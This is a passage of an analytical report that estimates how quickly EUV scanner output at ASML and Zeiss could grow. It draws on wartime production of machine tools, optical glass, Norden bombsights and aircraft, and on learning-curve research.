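Most of the growth came before the United States entered the war. By December 1941 the industry was delivering $100 million of machines a month, six times its 1939 average. In 1942 it averaged $128 million a month, just over three quarters of the $166 million the War Production Board had asked for.

Much of the early growth took place in buildings the makers already had. In 1940 output more than doubled while floor space grew by 30%, according to TIME's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. ASML is now similarly filling its spare cabins. The makers' backlog still grew faster than output, and by the end of 1940 it equaled about a year of work at full capacity.

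Cincinnati Milling, one of the largest makers, decided to expand in 1938, during a recession, because its managers thought the government was underestimating how many machine tools a war would take. By December 1941 the company had doubled its production space to 1.4 million square feet, according to American Machinist's *Machining for freedom* (1998). Sales rose from $13.7 million in 1939 to $31.5 million in 1940, with Britain buying more than half.

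The industry's workforce also grew quickly, from 43,000 to 110,000 in two years, or 1.6x a year. That is faster than the 1.41x a year that one-to-one training allows, but most recruits didn't have to become experts, and the Depression had left many people looking for work.

### How the government directed production

The American priority system grew in stages. In December 1940 the government extended export controls to many more types of machine tool so that foreign buyers could not outbid American arms factories. In March 1941 it restricted domestic deliveries too. Until then, toolmakers had been equipping car factories for new models as well as supplying aircraft and tank plants, TIME reported, and officials now told them to stop the work for new car models.

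By 1943 the War Production Board was issuing several kinds of order, listed in its guide *Priorities* (1943). Preference rating orders ranked some customers above others. Limitation orders restricted the production of less essential goods, and conservation orders restricted the use of scarce materials. The Board also allotted steel, copper and aluminium to war programmes and scheduled deliveries of scarce components.

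Other measures added capacity. The Monarch Machine Tool Company was the first American firm to run two shifts for war orders, according to American Machinist's *1940s*. William Knudsen, the former car executive in charge of defence production, scolded machine tool makers in 1940 for subcontracting too little. By 1942 Cincinnati Milling had 150 subcontractors and was getting castings from 27 outside foundries. The government also paid for new plants. The War Department built one of about 150,000 square feet beside the works of Giddings & Lewis, which made large boring and milling machines.

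Makers also needed a reason to start building before customers placed firm orders. The government could provide one through pool orders, committing to buy machines in bulk and assigning them to factories later. Makers could order castings immediately, and the government bore the risk that nobody would want the finished machines. The Senate committee counted more than $1 billion of these orders in the Korean War.

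All these measures worked mainly by moving resources between products. TIME reported that total American industrial production in January 1943 was 16% higher than a year earlier, and that experts thought it was close to its ceiling. Machine tool production could grow much faster because the industry was small. ASML's supply chain is also small compared with the European and American economies, so a state could give it many more people and materials without much sacrifice elsewhere.

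But general resources could not make up for a lack of particular skills. In *War Production in 1944* (1945), the War Production Board described shortages of materials and plant as largely solved by 1944. The remaining shortage was of labour, mostly of workers with particular skills in particular places.

### Why orders collapsed

Machine-tool output peaked in 1942, three years before the war ended. The last big government order for the aviation industry came that November. By then the weapons factories had most of the tools they needed, and few needed replacing because a lathe lasts for decades. Some orders were still outstanding in 1945, when cancellations rose from $3 million in January to $24 million in April and $27 million in August, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Metal Cutting Type Machine Tools, Cancellations of New Orders for United States*.

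The same could happen with scanners. If ASML doubled its output every year from 2027, it would build 520 scanners in 2029, and about 1,250 would be in use by the end of that year. If chipmakers then wanted no more than 1,250 and each scanner lasted 20 years, they would need only about 62 replacements a year, and ASML would have to cut production by almost 90%. This is an extreme case, since demand for AI chips may well keep growing. Still, a supplier that expects such a drop will want a guarantee that lasts well beyond the expansion.

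After the war, the American government made the bust worse. The industry had built about 800,000 machines during the war, and the government sold 300,000 surplus ones at 15 cents on the dollar, according to TIME's *The Key to Rearmament*. Some went to schools that had no use for them. The Des Moines University of Lawsonomy reportedly bought 62 for $4,480 and later resold 36 for $152,500. With so many cheap machines available, manufacturers sold few new ones. By July 1950 they were delivering $25 million worth a month, a fifth of the 1942 average.

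### The Korean War

The United States had to expand the industry again after the Korean War began in June 1950. Deliveries rose from $25 million in July 1950 to $86 million in January 1952, or about 2.3x a year. This was faster than in 1939–42, but it started from a slump and still didn't meet the military's needs. Jet engines needed new kinds of machine tools, which took longer to design and build. The Air Force cut its planned output from 2,400 engines a month to 800 and postponed the peak from 1953 to 1955.

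Harold Boyer, who oversaw military aircraft production, told the Senate committee that the early targets had been unrealistic and that the last cut was purely budgetary. The tool shortage therefore explains only part of the reduction. The shortage's effect is easier to see at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. The military had asked the company to double output in 9 months and triple it in 15, but it took 15 months to double and expected to need 24 to triple, partly because it was waiting for machine tools. Its output grew about 1.7x a year instead of the 2.4x to 2.5x that the military wanted.

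The government had lost much of the first year. Machine-tool makers asked for help in September 1950, but in January 1951 the government froze their prices, often at levels from before the war, even though wages and materials now cost more. They got price relief and better access to materials only from the summer of 1951. Deliveries then rose by almost 80% in six months, whereas the previous doubling had taken a year. Deliveries would probably have sped up somewhat anyway, as new workers learned their jobs.

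A priority system also needs a ranking, and the armed services took 18 months to agree on which weapons should get machine tools first. Meanwhile, toolmakers kept rearranging their schedules as one contractor after another claimed priority. Buick, which was making tank transmissions and preparing to build jet engines, had an official priority, but its master mechanic called it "just a hunting license". A mobilization for AI chips would require similar choices, for example if Zeiss and a maker of memory equipment both needed the same precision grinder.

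Training caused delays too. Warner & Swasey had 600 production workers in June 1950 and hired nearly 1,000 people in the next six months, and its efficiency fell by 37%. Even at the lower efficiency, 1,600 people would have made about 70% more than the original 600 if all the recruits had stayed and worked in production. But recruits often left. Bullard, another lathe maker, hired 2,871 people between January 1951 and February 1952 and lost 1,473.

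Machine-tool makers also had to equip their own plants before they could supply others, so in August 1951 the government gave them first claim on new machine tools. An EUV programme would similarly need to put Zeiss's measuring instruments and VDL's milling machines ahead of scanner parts.

### Which of these advantages does EUV have?

Wartime producers gained most from converting car plants, hiring idle workers and simplifying designs. American carmakers built their last passenger cars of the war in February 1942 and switched to aircraft, tanks and guns. Their factories already had foundries, machine tools and people who knew how to make engines. The nearest equivalent for assembling EUV scanners is the halls where ASML assembles DUV machines, though the chip industry needs those machines too. General engineering firms could make more frames and vacuum parts, but no car plant has equipment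 that could polish or measure an EUV mirror.

In September 1951, during the Korean War, the US government gave Bullard a contract under which Fisher Body, a division of General Motors, would build 757 of Bullard's precision lathes. Five months later, Fisher was within weeks of delivering the first one when the government cancelled the order, because the Air Force had overestimated its needs. Fisher's lathes would have cost about $90,600 each, compared with about $38,000 for those Bullard built itself. A government in a hurry might pay more than double for EUV scanners too. But a scanner would be harder for another manufacturer to build, because it has 100,000 parts, many of which only one firm knows how to make, while Bullard's lathe had about 850.

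ASML and its suppliers have less idle labour than American industry had in 1939. Their labour supply is more like that of the machine-tool makers in 1950, who struggled to recruit skilled people. Extra shifts could still raise output at suppliers that run their equipment for only part of the day.

Simplification also offers less for EUV. Shipyards could build one plain design repeatedly, as they did with the Liberty ship, and a tank works with a rough finish on most of its surfaces. A state could freeze the scanner's design and pause High-NA, but the remaining machine would still need moving parts that hold their position to within a nanometre. American Machinist describes a wartime grinder from Cincinnati Milling that finished fuel-injection parts to seven millionths of an inch (about 180 nanometres), then an unheard-of tolerance. The wartime makers of optical glass and bombsights faced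 problems closer to those of Zeiss.

The machine-tool industry also had hundreds of firms that could each expand on their own, so if one fell behind, the others could still deliver. In EUV production, a delay at Zeiss holds up every scanner.

### Were the cases chosen because they succeeded?

Denain and Rivière looked for wars and other shocks that had "forced rapid production ramp-ups", which excluded products whose output failed to grow. Their table therefore shows how fast output grows when a mobilization works. They acknowledge that the cases could be either too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. They could be too pessimistic because demand for useful robots might be far larger than any wartime order. The same is true of AI chips, but ASML already has more orders than it can fill, so more demand alone would do little to raise output.

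The United States failed to match Germany's heavy presses, giant machines that squeeze metal into shape, during the same war. Early on, Allied engineers found that captured German aircraft had large, unusually strong wing parts made in one piece. They correctly suspected that Germany had presses bigger than any in the United States. The largest could exert 30,000 tons of force. General Kenneth Wolfe told the Senate committee that the Air Force had urged a heavy-press programme in 1942. The United States completed one 18,000-ton press, in 1946, after the war had ended.

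Large presses are a closer comparison to EUV scanners than tanks are, because they are huge capital goods that industry builds in very small numbers. The delay in building them may reflect a lack of support rather than a limit on how fast the United States could build, since aircraft makers still thought in 1948 that their needs didn't justify the cost. When the government eventually committed about $400 million to 17 large presses, it expected the first to be ready for testing in late 1953 and most of the rest about a year later.

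American submarine production has stayed roughly flat since 2022, with an annual multiplier of about 1x, despite heavy federal spending. If Epoch's table included presses and submarines, its range would start at no growth.

ASML is unlikely to do that badly, because it has a working design, a trained workforce and growing output. But it lacks much of what helped machine tool production grow almost 2x a year for three years, so that rate looks more like a best case than a typical one. Pratt & Whitney's 1.7x may be a better guide for a demanding product whose maker has to wait for special equipment. Even that could be too high for scanners, because Pratt & Whitney was partly returning to a scale it had reached before. It expected to reach only 60% of its Second World War peak after tripling its output, while ASML has never built more than about 70 EUV machines in a year.

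## What happened when hand-fitted instruments had to be mass-produced?

Optical glass is a closer match for EUV mirrors than machine tools are, and American output of it grew even faster. US factories made 2,850 pounds of usable optical glass in April 1917, when the country entered the First World War, and 79,275 pounds in October 1918, according to the Army's official account, *The Manufacture of Optical Glass and of Optical Systems* (Wright, 1921). That is a 28-fold increase in 18 months, or about ninefold a year.

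In the Second World War, American industry also had to mass-produce the Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer that a small firm had been building by hand. Both products depended on skilled workers and tight tolerances, meaning that parts could stray very little from their design. If their makers reached high output mainly by loosening those tolerances, we can infer little about scanners from these cases, because a scanner with loose tolerances can't print an advanced chip.

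### Optical glass in 1917

Armies needed optical glass for the lenses and prisms in rangefinders, gun sights and binoculars. This glass has to be far more uniform than window glass, because slight variations in composition leave streaks that bend light and spoil the image. It also has to be almost colourless and free of bubbles and internal strain.

Before World War I, most of the world's optical glass came from the Schott works in Jena, Germany. American instrument makers found it cheaper to import the glass than to learn how to make it. When the United States entered the war, Bausch & Lomb, in Rochester, New York, was the only American company making it in quantity. The company produced about 2,000 pounds a month, but the government estimated that it needed 2,000 pounds a day, according to Wills, in *How the Great War Changed the Optics Industry*.

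The government asked for help from the Geophysical Laboratory of the Carnegie Institution, whose scientists studied molten rock. They had never run a glassworks, but they knew how mixtures like glass behave at high temperatures. Frederick Wright, who later wrote the official account, went to Rochester in late April with a group of colleagues, and they gradually took charge of individual factory operations. Britain and France could have saved them time by sharing their recipes, but refused for fear of harming their own glassmakers.

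To make the glass, workers heated a large clay pot for days, filled it with sand and other ingredients, and melted them at about 1,400 °C. They stirred the melt for hours to remove streaks, let it cool, and broke up the glass to find good pieces. They then pressed these into plates and annealed them (reheated and slowly cooled them) to relieve strain.

### What the scientists had to discover

Glassmakers kept their recipes secret, so the team began by comparing published analyses of about 110 German glasses. Wright found rules linking a glass's ingredients to how it bends light. With these rules, the team could get a recipe right in one or two trial melts, where the older method had sometimes taken 150.

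Even a correct recipe gave bad glass if the ingredients were impure. The team had to find quarries that could supply sand with less than 0.02% iron oxide. Potassium carbonate had come from Germany, and a Chicago fertilizer company needed months of experiments to make it pure enough.

The clay pots were a worse problem. They contained about 2% iron oxide, and the molten glass dissolved some of the clay. Losing one millimetre of the pot's inner wall could raise the iron in the glass from 0.02% to 0.04%, enough to tint it green or yellow. Sometimes the glass dissolved a hole through the pot. The scientists tried removing the iron from the pots with chlorine gas, which took out up to 80% of it but left the walls porous. They gave up when potmakers found better clays.

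Much of the remaining work was measuring and controlling what craftsmen had judged by eye. The team measured furnace temperatures with instruments and wrote schedules for stirring and cooling each type of glass. Monthly output barely grew at first, then rose very quickly.

| Month | Usable glass (pounds) |
|---|---|
| April 1917 | 2,850 |
| August 1917 | 4,800 |
| October 1917 | 15,645 |
| December 1917 | 42,451 |
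| April 1918 | 24,363 |
| June 1918 | 69,328 |
| October 1918 | 79,275 |

Output grew almost ninefold between August and December 1917. Growth then slowed to about 2.1x a year, close to the rate for machine tools in 1939–42. Two other factories, at the Spencer Lens Company and Pittsburgh Plate Glass, supplied perhaps a third of the later increase. The country first reached 2,000 pounds a day in June 1918, 14 months after it entered the war.

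### Why it took 14 months

Not knowing the process accounts for much of the slow start, but probably not all of it. Potmakers built most pots by hand and then had to let them dry for three to six months. Even if Wright had known the process in April, better pots ordered that month would not have been ready until sometime between July and October.

Training also took time. Wright says one of the chief difficulties was that managers, foremen and workers didn't appreciate how precise the work had to be. He thought a physicist or chemist was better placed to make optical glass than a plate-glass maker with years of experience and fixed ideas. Carl Keuffel, an instrument maker who had built his own furnace before America entered the war, similarly wrote in *Pyrometry As Applied To Manufacture Of Optical Glass* (Keuffel, 1919) that practical glass men had failed until technically trained people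 took up the problem. Both men favored people with backgrounds like their own, but the output figures support their view.

The causes are harder to separate at Pittsburgh Plate Glass. The government had paired the company with the National Bureau of Standards, and after eight months they had produced nothing. Carnegie Science's *The Optical Glass Rivalry* attributes the failure to a lack of cooperation between them. But Carnegie ran the competing team, and its account favors its own side. It credits Bausch & Lomb with almost 40,000 pounds a month by October 1917, more than twice Wright's figure for the whole country. The historian Stephen Sambrook points to the equipment instead. In *No Gunnery Without Glass*, he writes that attempts to modify the existing plant failed and that the company made good glass only after it installed new furnaces. Wright's colleagues took charge there in December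 1917, and Pittsburgh ended the war as the second-largest producer.

Owners' reluctance to expand was clearer in Britain. Chance Brothers, the only British maker of optical glass, had lost money on new types and found that customers preferred the German product. It expected a short war, after which those customers would go back to Schott, the German maker. From August 1914 to April 1915, the War Office made little progress in persuading the company to expand.

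The new Ministry of Munitions then offered Chance money, scientific help and an effective monopoly on future military orders. Chance could also use the new plant for commercial work. The offer almost immediately ended the company's reluctance, which had set Britain back roughly eight months, and Chance started expanding before it signed the contract.

### Did the Americans give up quality?

Schott's catalogue listed hundreds of types of glass, but the American programme made only six and told designers to build instruments around them. Britain kept its existing instrument designs and was making at least 70 types of glass by the end of the war. Its output rose from about 1,000 pounds a month to more than 20,000 in a little over four years, roughly doubling each year. Making fewer types probably helped the Americans grow faster, but it can't explain the whole difference, because they also put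 scientists into the factories from the beginning.

The evidence on quality is more mixed. In March 1918 Wright reported that Bausch & Lomb's glass matched the best European glass except for negligible differences in transparency. In his official account, which covers all the factories, he called the average quality only "fair and satisfactory for war-time purposes". The production figures include two grades, A and B. The Army could use poorer glass in field glasses and save the best for instruments such as rangefinders.

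By a rough calculation, accepting grade B glass raised output in November 1917 by at most about 50%. The country made about 30,500 pounds of usable glass that month, including more than 20,000 pounds of grade A from Bausch & Lomb alone. Without grade B, output would still have grown at least sevenfold since April.

Better control increased the output of usable glass, because glassmakers had been throwing most of their glass away. They normally considered a pot satisfactory if 10–20% of its glass was good. During the war the factories raised this to 30–35%, which roughly doubled the usable glass from each pot. They also held some tolerances tightly. In one batch of 1,019 plates, 93.5% had little enough strain to fall into the best of Wright's four classes.

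### The Norden bombsight

Carl Norden, a Dutch engineer working in the United States, got his first bombsight contract from the Navy in January 1920, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship systems command. The model that became famous was ready for production in 1931. The bombardier kept a small telescope pointed at the target while the machine calculated the aircraft's ground speed and when to release the bombs. Gyroscopes kept the sight steady. Each sight weighed about 50 pounds and had some 2,000 parts, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Norden Bombsight*.

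Craftsmen at Norden's firm built the early sights by hand, adjusting each part until it worked with the parts around it. Mass production removes this adjustment, so it often needs tighter tolerances. Suppose the gap between a shaft and its bearing has to be within 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of the design. A craftsman can start with a shaft that is 10 micrometres too thick and polish it until it fits. For any shaft to fit any bearing, a factory has to make both to within about 1 micrometre.

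The bearings also needed care after the sight left the factory. The electric motors shed carbon dust, which got into the gyroscope bearings and increased friction. Crews had to clean and oil the bearings repeatedly, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Bombsight War* (1989). Even a well-made sight could become inaccurate if it was poorly maintained.

Supply was a problem long before the war. The Army chose the Norden bombsight for its bombers in 1934 but had to buy it through the Navy, which controlled production. By January 1936 Norden couldn't meet the Navy's own orders, so the Navy stopped deliveries to the Army. The Army turned to Sperry, a rival gyroscope maker, whose S-1 bombsight was less accurate. The Army stopped S-1 production only in 1943, when it had enough Nordens, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*. The military bought 90,000 Nordens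 in total for $1.1 billion, or about $12,000 each.

The design was finished by 1931, so not knowing how to build the sights can't explain the later shortage. Hand fitting limited how much the original firm could make, and new factories had to compete for scarce machine tools. But the Navy's control made the shortage much worse. *America's Pursuit of Precision Bombing, 1910-1945* reports that the Navy kept three-quarters of the sights during the war, though it had little need for them. If the Navy had released half of its share, the Army could have had two and a half times as many.

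Wartime shortages eventually led the Navy to let the Army set up its own production of the sights. The Army's main contractor was the Victor Adding Machine Company, which already had people and equipment for similar work because adding machines are also full of small gears and levers. But within a year of starting production, Victor's sights came under scrutiny for inaccuracy, and the Army later cancelled the contract. Victor probably lacked some of the original firm's skill in fitting and adjusting the sights, although its poor relations with the Army and Navy may also have contributed.

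### How much accuracy did mass production cost?

In tests of the Norden bombsight before the war, half of the bombs landed within 150 feet of the target. In combat in 1943, that distance averaged 1,200 feet. *Deconstructing the myth of the Norden Bombsight* (Tremblay, 2010) calls the bombsight a failure in the war. But pilots in combat had to deal with clouds and enemy fire, so most of the gap may have nothing to do with how well factories built the sights.

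If the errors from the sight and from everything else are independent, they combine as

$$E = \sqrt{E_{\text{sight}}^2 + E_{\text{other}}^2}$$

Suppose the sight caused all of the 150-foot error in the tests. The other errors in combat would then have been about 1,190 feet. If mass production had doubled the sight's error to 300 feet, the combined error would have risen only from 1,200 to about 1,230 feet. Combat results therefore can't show whether the mass-produced sights were worse. They suggest that the Army could have accepted somewhat looser tolerances with little effect on bombing accuracy.

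The Army seems not to have deliberately traded precision for quantity, at least with Victor, since it objected to the inaccurate sights. Any loss of precision was probably a production failure. In optical glass the trade was deliberate, but it accounts for only a small part of the growth.

### Why a scanner has less slack

| Product | What it consists of | Measure of precision | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
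| Optical glass | Six recipes | Strain that shifts light by under 5 nanometres per centimetre (best class) | About 650,000 pounds in 19 months |
| Norden bombsight | About 2,000 parts | Half of bombs within 150 feet in tests | 90,000 sights |
| EUV projection optics | Six mirrors | Roughness of 42 picometres (High-NA) | About 65 low-NA sets in 2026 |

These measures describe different things, so their ratios mean little. The wavelength of the light is a better guide. Wartime instruments used visible light, with a wavelength of around 550 nanometres, about 40 times that of EUV, so an optics maker has to keep errors about 40 times smaller to control EUV light equally well.

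Roughness shows the effect. When light hits a mirror head-on, the share that scatters is approximately

$$1 - e^{-(4\pi\sigma/\lambda)^2}$$

where σ is the roughness and λ the wavelength. At 42 picometres, each mirror scatters about 0.15% of EUV light, and six mirrors together scatter about 1%. If the mirrors were ten times rougher, the bumps would still be only about two silicon atoms high, but the six mirrors would scatter about 60% of the light. Some of it would land on parts of the chip that should stay dark. With visible light, each of those rougher mirrors would scatter less than 0.01%.

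Doubling the roughness would increase the total loss only from 1% to about 4%, so Zeiss may be able to accept slightly rougher mirrors. They would still have to meet the requirements for shape and coating. Zeiss also can't sell its poorer mirrors for less demanding uses, as a glassmaker could with grade B glass.

### What Zeiss could learn from this

The ninefold jump in glass output in late 1917 is a poor guide for EUV because it came from solving problems that German glassmakers had solved long before. Zeiss already knows how to make its mirrors. The growth of 2.1x a year after December 1917 is more relevant, but the glassmakers behind it could still improve their methods much faster than Zeiss can.

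A melt took one or two days. If cooling and inspection took another week, the team could have run about 25 experiments in seven months, each building on the last. If an EUV mirror takes six months to make, Zeiss can complete only one such experiment in that time. Zeiss can learn faster by testing individual steps, such as polishing or coating, on small samples. A mobilization should pay for enough instruments to run these tests without interrupting production.

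Zeiss probably also has less waste to eliminate. If it already accepts nine out of ten mirrors, accepting all of them would raise output by only 11%. Eliminating rejects could double output only if Zeiss were rejecting at least half of its mirrors.

The trouble with clay pots does apply to EUV. The pots were simple, but their long lead time held up a programme that had some of the country's best scientists. An EUV programme should look early for similar items, such as mirror blanks or polishing materials, and test new suppliers' samples before it depends on them. Victor's experience suggests the same caution with complex parts, so a new supplier should pass tests on a small batch before the programme counts on its full output.

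Wright also recommended that inspectors report to their own department, because foremen would otherwise judge their own work. This separation would matter more under pressure to ship more scanners, because a foreman could meet a monthly target by passing a flawed mirror.

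## What do learning curves predict?

Wartime glassmakers got more usable glass from each pot as they gained experience. Similarly, in many industries, a factory needs less labour to make each unit the more units it has already made. The best-known formula for this, Wright's law, comes from aircraft manufacturing. It can be used to estimate roughly how many more EUV scanners ASML and its suppliers could build with the same number of people as they gain experience.

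### Wright's law

Theodore Wright (not the Frederick Wright of the optical-glass programme) was director of engineering at the American aircraft company Curtiss-Wright. In 1936 he published graphs showing how the cost of an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of the same type. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line, which corresponds to the formula

$$y = a x^{-b}$$

Here x is the number of aircraft built so far, y is the labour per aircraft, a is the labour for the first one, and b sets how quickly labour falls. When x doubles, labour changes by a factor of

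$$\frac{a(2x)^{-b}}{a x^{-b}} = 2^{-b}$$

The x cancels, so every doubling cuts the labour per aircraft by the same share, whether the factory goes from one aircraft to two or from 1,000 to 2,000. On an "80 percent curve", each doubling leaves 80% of the labour, which makes b about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. The hundredth takes about 22,700, and the factory must build another hundred to cut that by another 20%.

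Colasuonno (1967) reports in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* that Wright's y was the average hours per aircraft for all those built so far, while later engineers often used the hours for the latest one. The choice makes little difference here, because both measures fall by the same share each time the number of aircraft built doubles. The total labour for x aircraft is $a x^{1-b}$, so one more takes about $(1-b)a x^{-b}$, which is lower than the average of $a x^{-b}$ but falls at the same rate.

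Wright had little data. One of his cases covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*. Wright also assumed that the design didn't change much during production.

Wright gave several reasons for the fall in cost. Workers became more proficient, and fewer design changes interrupted them. Larger orders spread machine setup time over more aircraft, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, and counts only one of his explanations as clearly organizational learning. The distinction matters for a mobilization because a state can order in bulk and pay for tooling at the start, before experience builds up.

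### Liberty ships

The standard example of a learning curve is the Liberty ship, a plain cargo ship. The United States built about 2,700 of them in the Second World War. The early ones each took more than a million hours of labour and roughly 230 days from laying the keel to delivery. Later in the war, a typical ship took about half a million hours and 40 days.

The fall in labour is about what Wright's law predicts. A yard that went from its 10th ship to its 160th doubled its experience four times, and four doublings on an 80% curve would cut labour per ship by 59%.

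Days fell more than hours because the yards put more people to work on each ship at once. They also welded large sections together elsewhere and lifted them into place, so some of the work no longer counted towards the days after keel-laying.

Earlier researchers had credited most of the fall in hours to experience. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, collected data from wartime records on the yards' equipment and the quality of their ships. The yards added equipment as they built more ships, and a worker with a better crane needs fewer hours even without learning anything. Thompson's estimates of learning changed considerably once he included the equipment. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, summarize his result as showing that more capital produced most of the improvement.

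Thompson also found that some of the gain came from lowering quality. Some of the welded hulls cracked, and a few ships broke in two. A cargo ship with a small crack may still deliver its cargo, but a scanner with a comparable fault can't print chips.

The Liberty shipyards seem to have kept what they learned. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) estimates a much lower rate of forgetting than earlier studies had reported, possibly zero. That is mildly encouraging for ASML, which has to keep its skills through slow years such as 2023 to 2025.

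### Is experience the cause?

Boeing's B-17 bomber shows how hard it is to separate the effect of experience from everything else that changes during a war. The first five aircraft of the main production version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316 hours. Boeing had doubled its experience about ten times by then, so labour per aircraft fell by roughly 20% per doubling between those two dates. Mishina's fit to all 40 months of data gives 28%, so the estimated learning rate depends a good deal on the method, even in a well-documented case.

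Over the same period, monthly deliveries rose from five aircraft to a peak of 362. A factory that makes 362 aircraft a month can give each worker a narrower job and buy tools that wouldn't be worth their cost at five a month. The fall in hours per aircraft could therefore have come from the scale of production, from experience, or from both. When Boeing began to cut B-17 production, hours per aircraft rose again, to 21,357 in December 1944, although cumulative output was still growing. Mishina rejected cumulative output as the cause of the savings.

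Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours spent on each car kept falling. Lafond and colleagues use this example to explain why war production is useful for studying learning. Wartime output rose and fell with the needs of the battlefield, whereas peacetime output usually grows steadily, so experience and time rise together and nobody can tell which one lowers costs.

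One study collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity and data on overall cost changes for more than 500 military products. On average, about half of the fall in cost was associated with experience and half with the passage of time, which would include general improvements in technology. The effect of experience varied widely between products.

### Aircraft plants under pressure

In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) looked for a better test of whether demand itself makes factories more productive. The usual comparison, between production lines with more and less experience, is misleading because the US government tended to give orders to plants it expected to deliver. Ilzetzki found that the more experienced lines had already been more productive in the preceding year, so they may have received orders because they were productive.

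He got around this by using changes in military strategy. If the armed forces suddenly needed more bombers, for example, every bomber plant tended to get more orders, whether or not it was improving. He predicted demand for each production line from the output of all the other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. He then compared how the lines' productivity changed over the next 12 months.

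A line with 1% more demand became about a third of a percent more productive. This held for both labour productivity and total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In plants that had been using their buildings and machines most intensively, labour productivity rose 60% more than in other plants, and total factor productivity rose twice as much.

The busy plants had the strongest reasons to change how they worked. Many switched from custom building to production lines. The busy plants also moved about 10% of production hours to subcontractors within six months of a rise in demand, while the less busy plants did not increase outsourcing.

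ASML's recent cut of about 30% in the time each scanner spends in a cabin looks similar. In the few quarters this took, the total number of EUV machines ever built probably grew by less than 25%. On an 80% learning curve, that growth would reduce the time by at most 7%. ASML achieved the rest by deciding to work differently in response to rising demand.

If Ilzetzki's ratio held for a doubling of demand, productivity would rise by about 26%, so a plant would still need nearly 60% more labour and capital. A doubling is a much larger change than his estimate describes. His result also doesn't settle the argument about experience, because he could not cleanly separate past from current production.

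### Did the war make manufacturing less productive?

Field (2023), in *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*, reaches a gloomier conclusion for American manufacturing as a whole. He calculates that total factor productivity, which had grown by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, leaving it nearly a fifth lower. It recovered only partly after the war, so it fell by an average of 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948.

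Field blames the wartime fall in US productivity on shortages and sudden changes in what factories made. Some firms hoarded materials in case they couldn't get more, and others stopped work for lack of them. In his account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023), learning helped in 1942–43, but too little to make up for the sharp drop of the previous year.

*The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025) explains how every product can get cheaper while productivity falls overall. Suppose an economy makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s, and the cost of each one falls. It then stops to retool for the newer B-29, which costs much more at first but also gets cheaper. Costs fall during each production run, but the changeover may have wiped out the gain.

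Whether it did depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. The B-29 cost about three times as much on average, but it could fly farther and carry more. No market set a price for either aircraft, and munitions made up about 40% of manufacturing in 1944, so Field's figures for the war years are uncertain, as he acknowledges. His comparison of 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because civilian goods made up most of manufacturing in both years.

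Much of the conflict between Field and Ilzetzki arises because they measured different things. Ilzetzki compared production lines in the same month, so a shortage that hurt all of them equally would not show up in his results. He also treated an aircraft as a new model whenever its design changed, which removes the jump in hours at a changeover. Field's total includes both effects. A line with more orders could therefore improve faster than other lines while manufacturing as a whole got worse.

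They still give different impressions of the war. In Ilzetzki's data, the aircraft industry used about 2.5 times as much labour and floor space at its peak as in January 1942, and built 3.5 times as many aircraft. But those figures cover only one industry, and they start after many plants had already gone through start-up.

Ilzetzki's evidence applies better to ASML and Zeiss, which would be making more of what they already make. Field's applies more to the machine shops that would have to drop other work and learn to make scanner parts. Field's evidence also suggests that whoever runs a priority system should watch for hoarding, since a supplier that expects shortages has good reason to order twice as many bearings as it needs.

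### The calculation for EUV

ASML had sold a little over 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025, and Patel's forecast implies about 700 by the end of 2030. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2 \frac{700}{300} \approx 1.2$$

On an 80 percent curve, the 700th machine would take $0.8^{1.2}$, or about 76%, of the labour of the 300th, so the same staff could build 31% more machines. Spread over five years, that gain is 1.06x a year, compared with the 1.3x that ASML plans for 2027.

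The result depends on the slope. Colasuonno cites a 1952 study by Werner Hirsch that found a 75.4 percent curve for assembly work and an 87.1 percent curve for machining. Machining improves more slowly because the machine sets much of the pace. The table also shows an 89 percent curve. An 80 percent curve becomes an 89 percent curve if only half of the effect comes from experience, as Lafond and colleagues found on average.

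| Curve | Labour saved from machine 300 to 700 | Extra output from the same staff |
|---|---|---|
| 75.4% (assembly) | 29% | 41% |
| 80% | 24% | 31% |
| 87.1% (machining) | 16% | 18% |
| 89% (half of the 80% effect) | 13% | 15% |

ASML's work is mostly assembly, while Zeiss's mirror-making is closer to machining because robots and ion beams do much of it. If the optics limit output, the lower rows are more relevant.

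These numbers are all rough. The economist Armen Alchian tested how well learning curves predicted the labour needed to build the first thousand aircraft of a given type. Colasuonno reports that even a curve fitted to the manufacturer's own record was wrong by 22% on average. That error is nearly as large as the whole saving on the 80 percent curve.

The savings are small because ASML has already gone through most of the doublings in cumulative output it ever will. The first 300 scanners included more than eight doublings, enough to cut labour per scanner by 84% on an 80% curve. A large Liberty yard also built about 300 ships, but in around three years, so all eight of its doublings came during the mobilization. ASML would have to bring its total to about 77,000 scanners to get another eight. Counting parts instead of machines gives the same result, since Zeiss's total would go from 1,800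 projection mirrors to 4,200, which is still 1.2 doublings.

Scanners may also have started partway down the curve, because ASML and Zeiss had decades of experience with DUV machines. The Stanford Research Institute's version of the formula adds this earlier experience to x. If that experience was worth 100 EUV scanners, going from 300 to 700 counts as going from 400 to 800, which is one doubling and a saving of 20%.

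Faster production would bring faster learning. The Boston Consulting Group, which popularized the curve in the 1960s, pointed out that the yearly saving shrinks towards zero if output stays flat, but holds steady if cumulative output grows by a constant percentage each year. ASML would reach a cumulative total of 700 machines around the end of 2029 if shipments grew 1.3x a year, or in late 2028 if they doubled every year from 2027.

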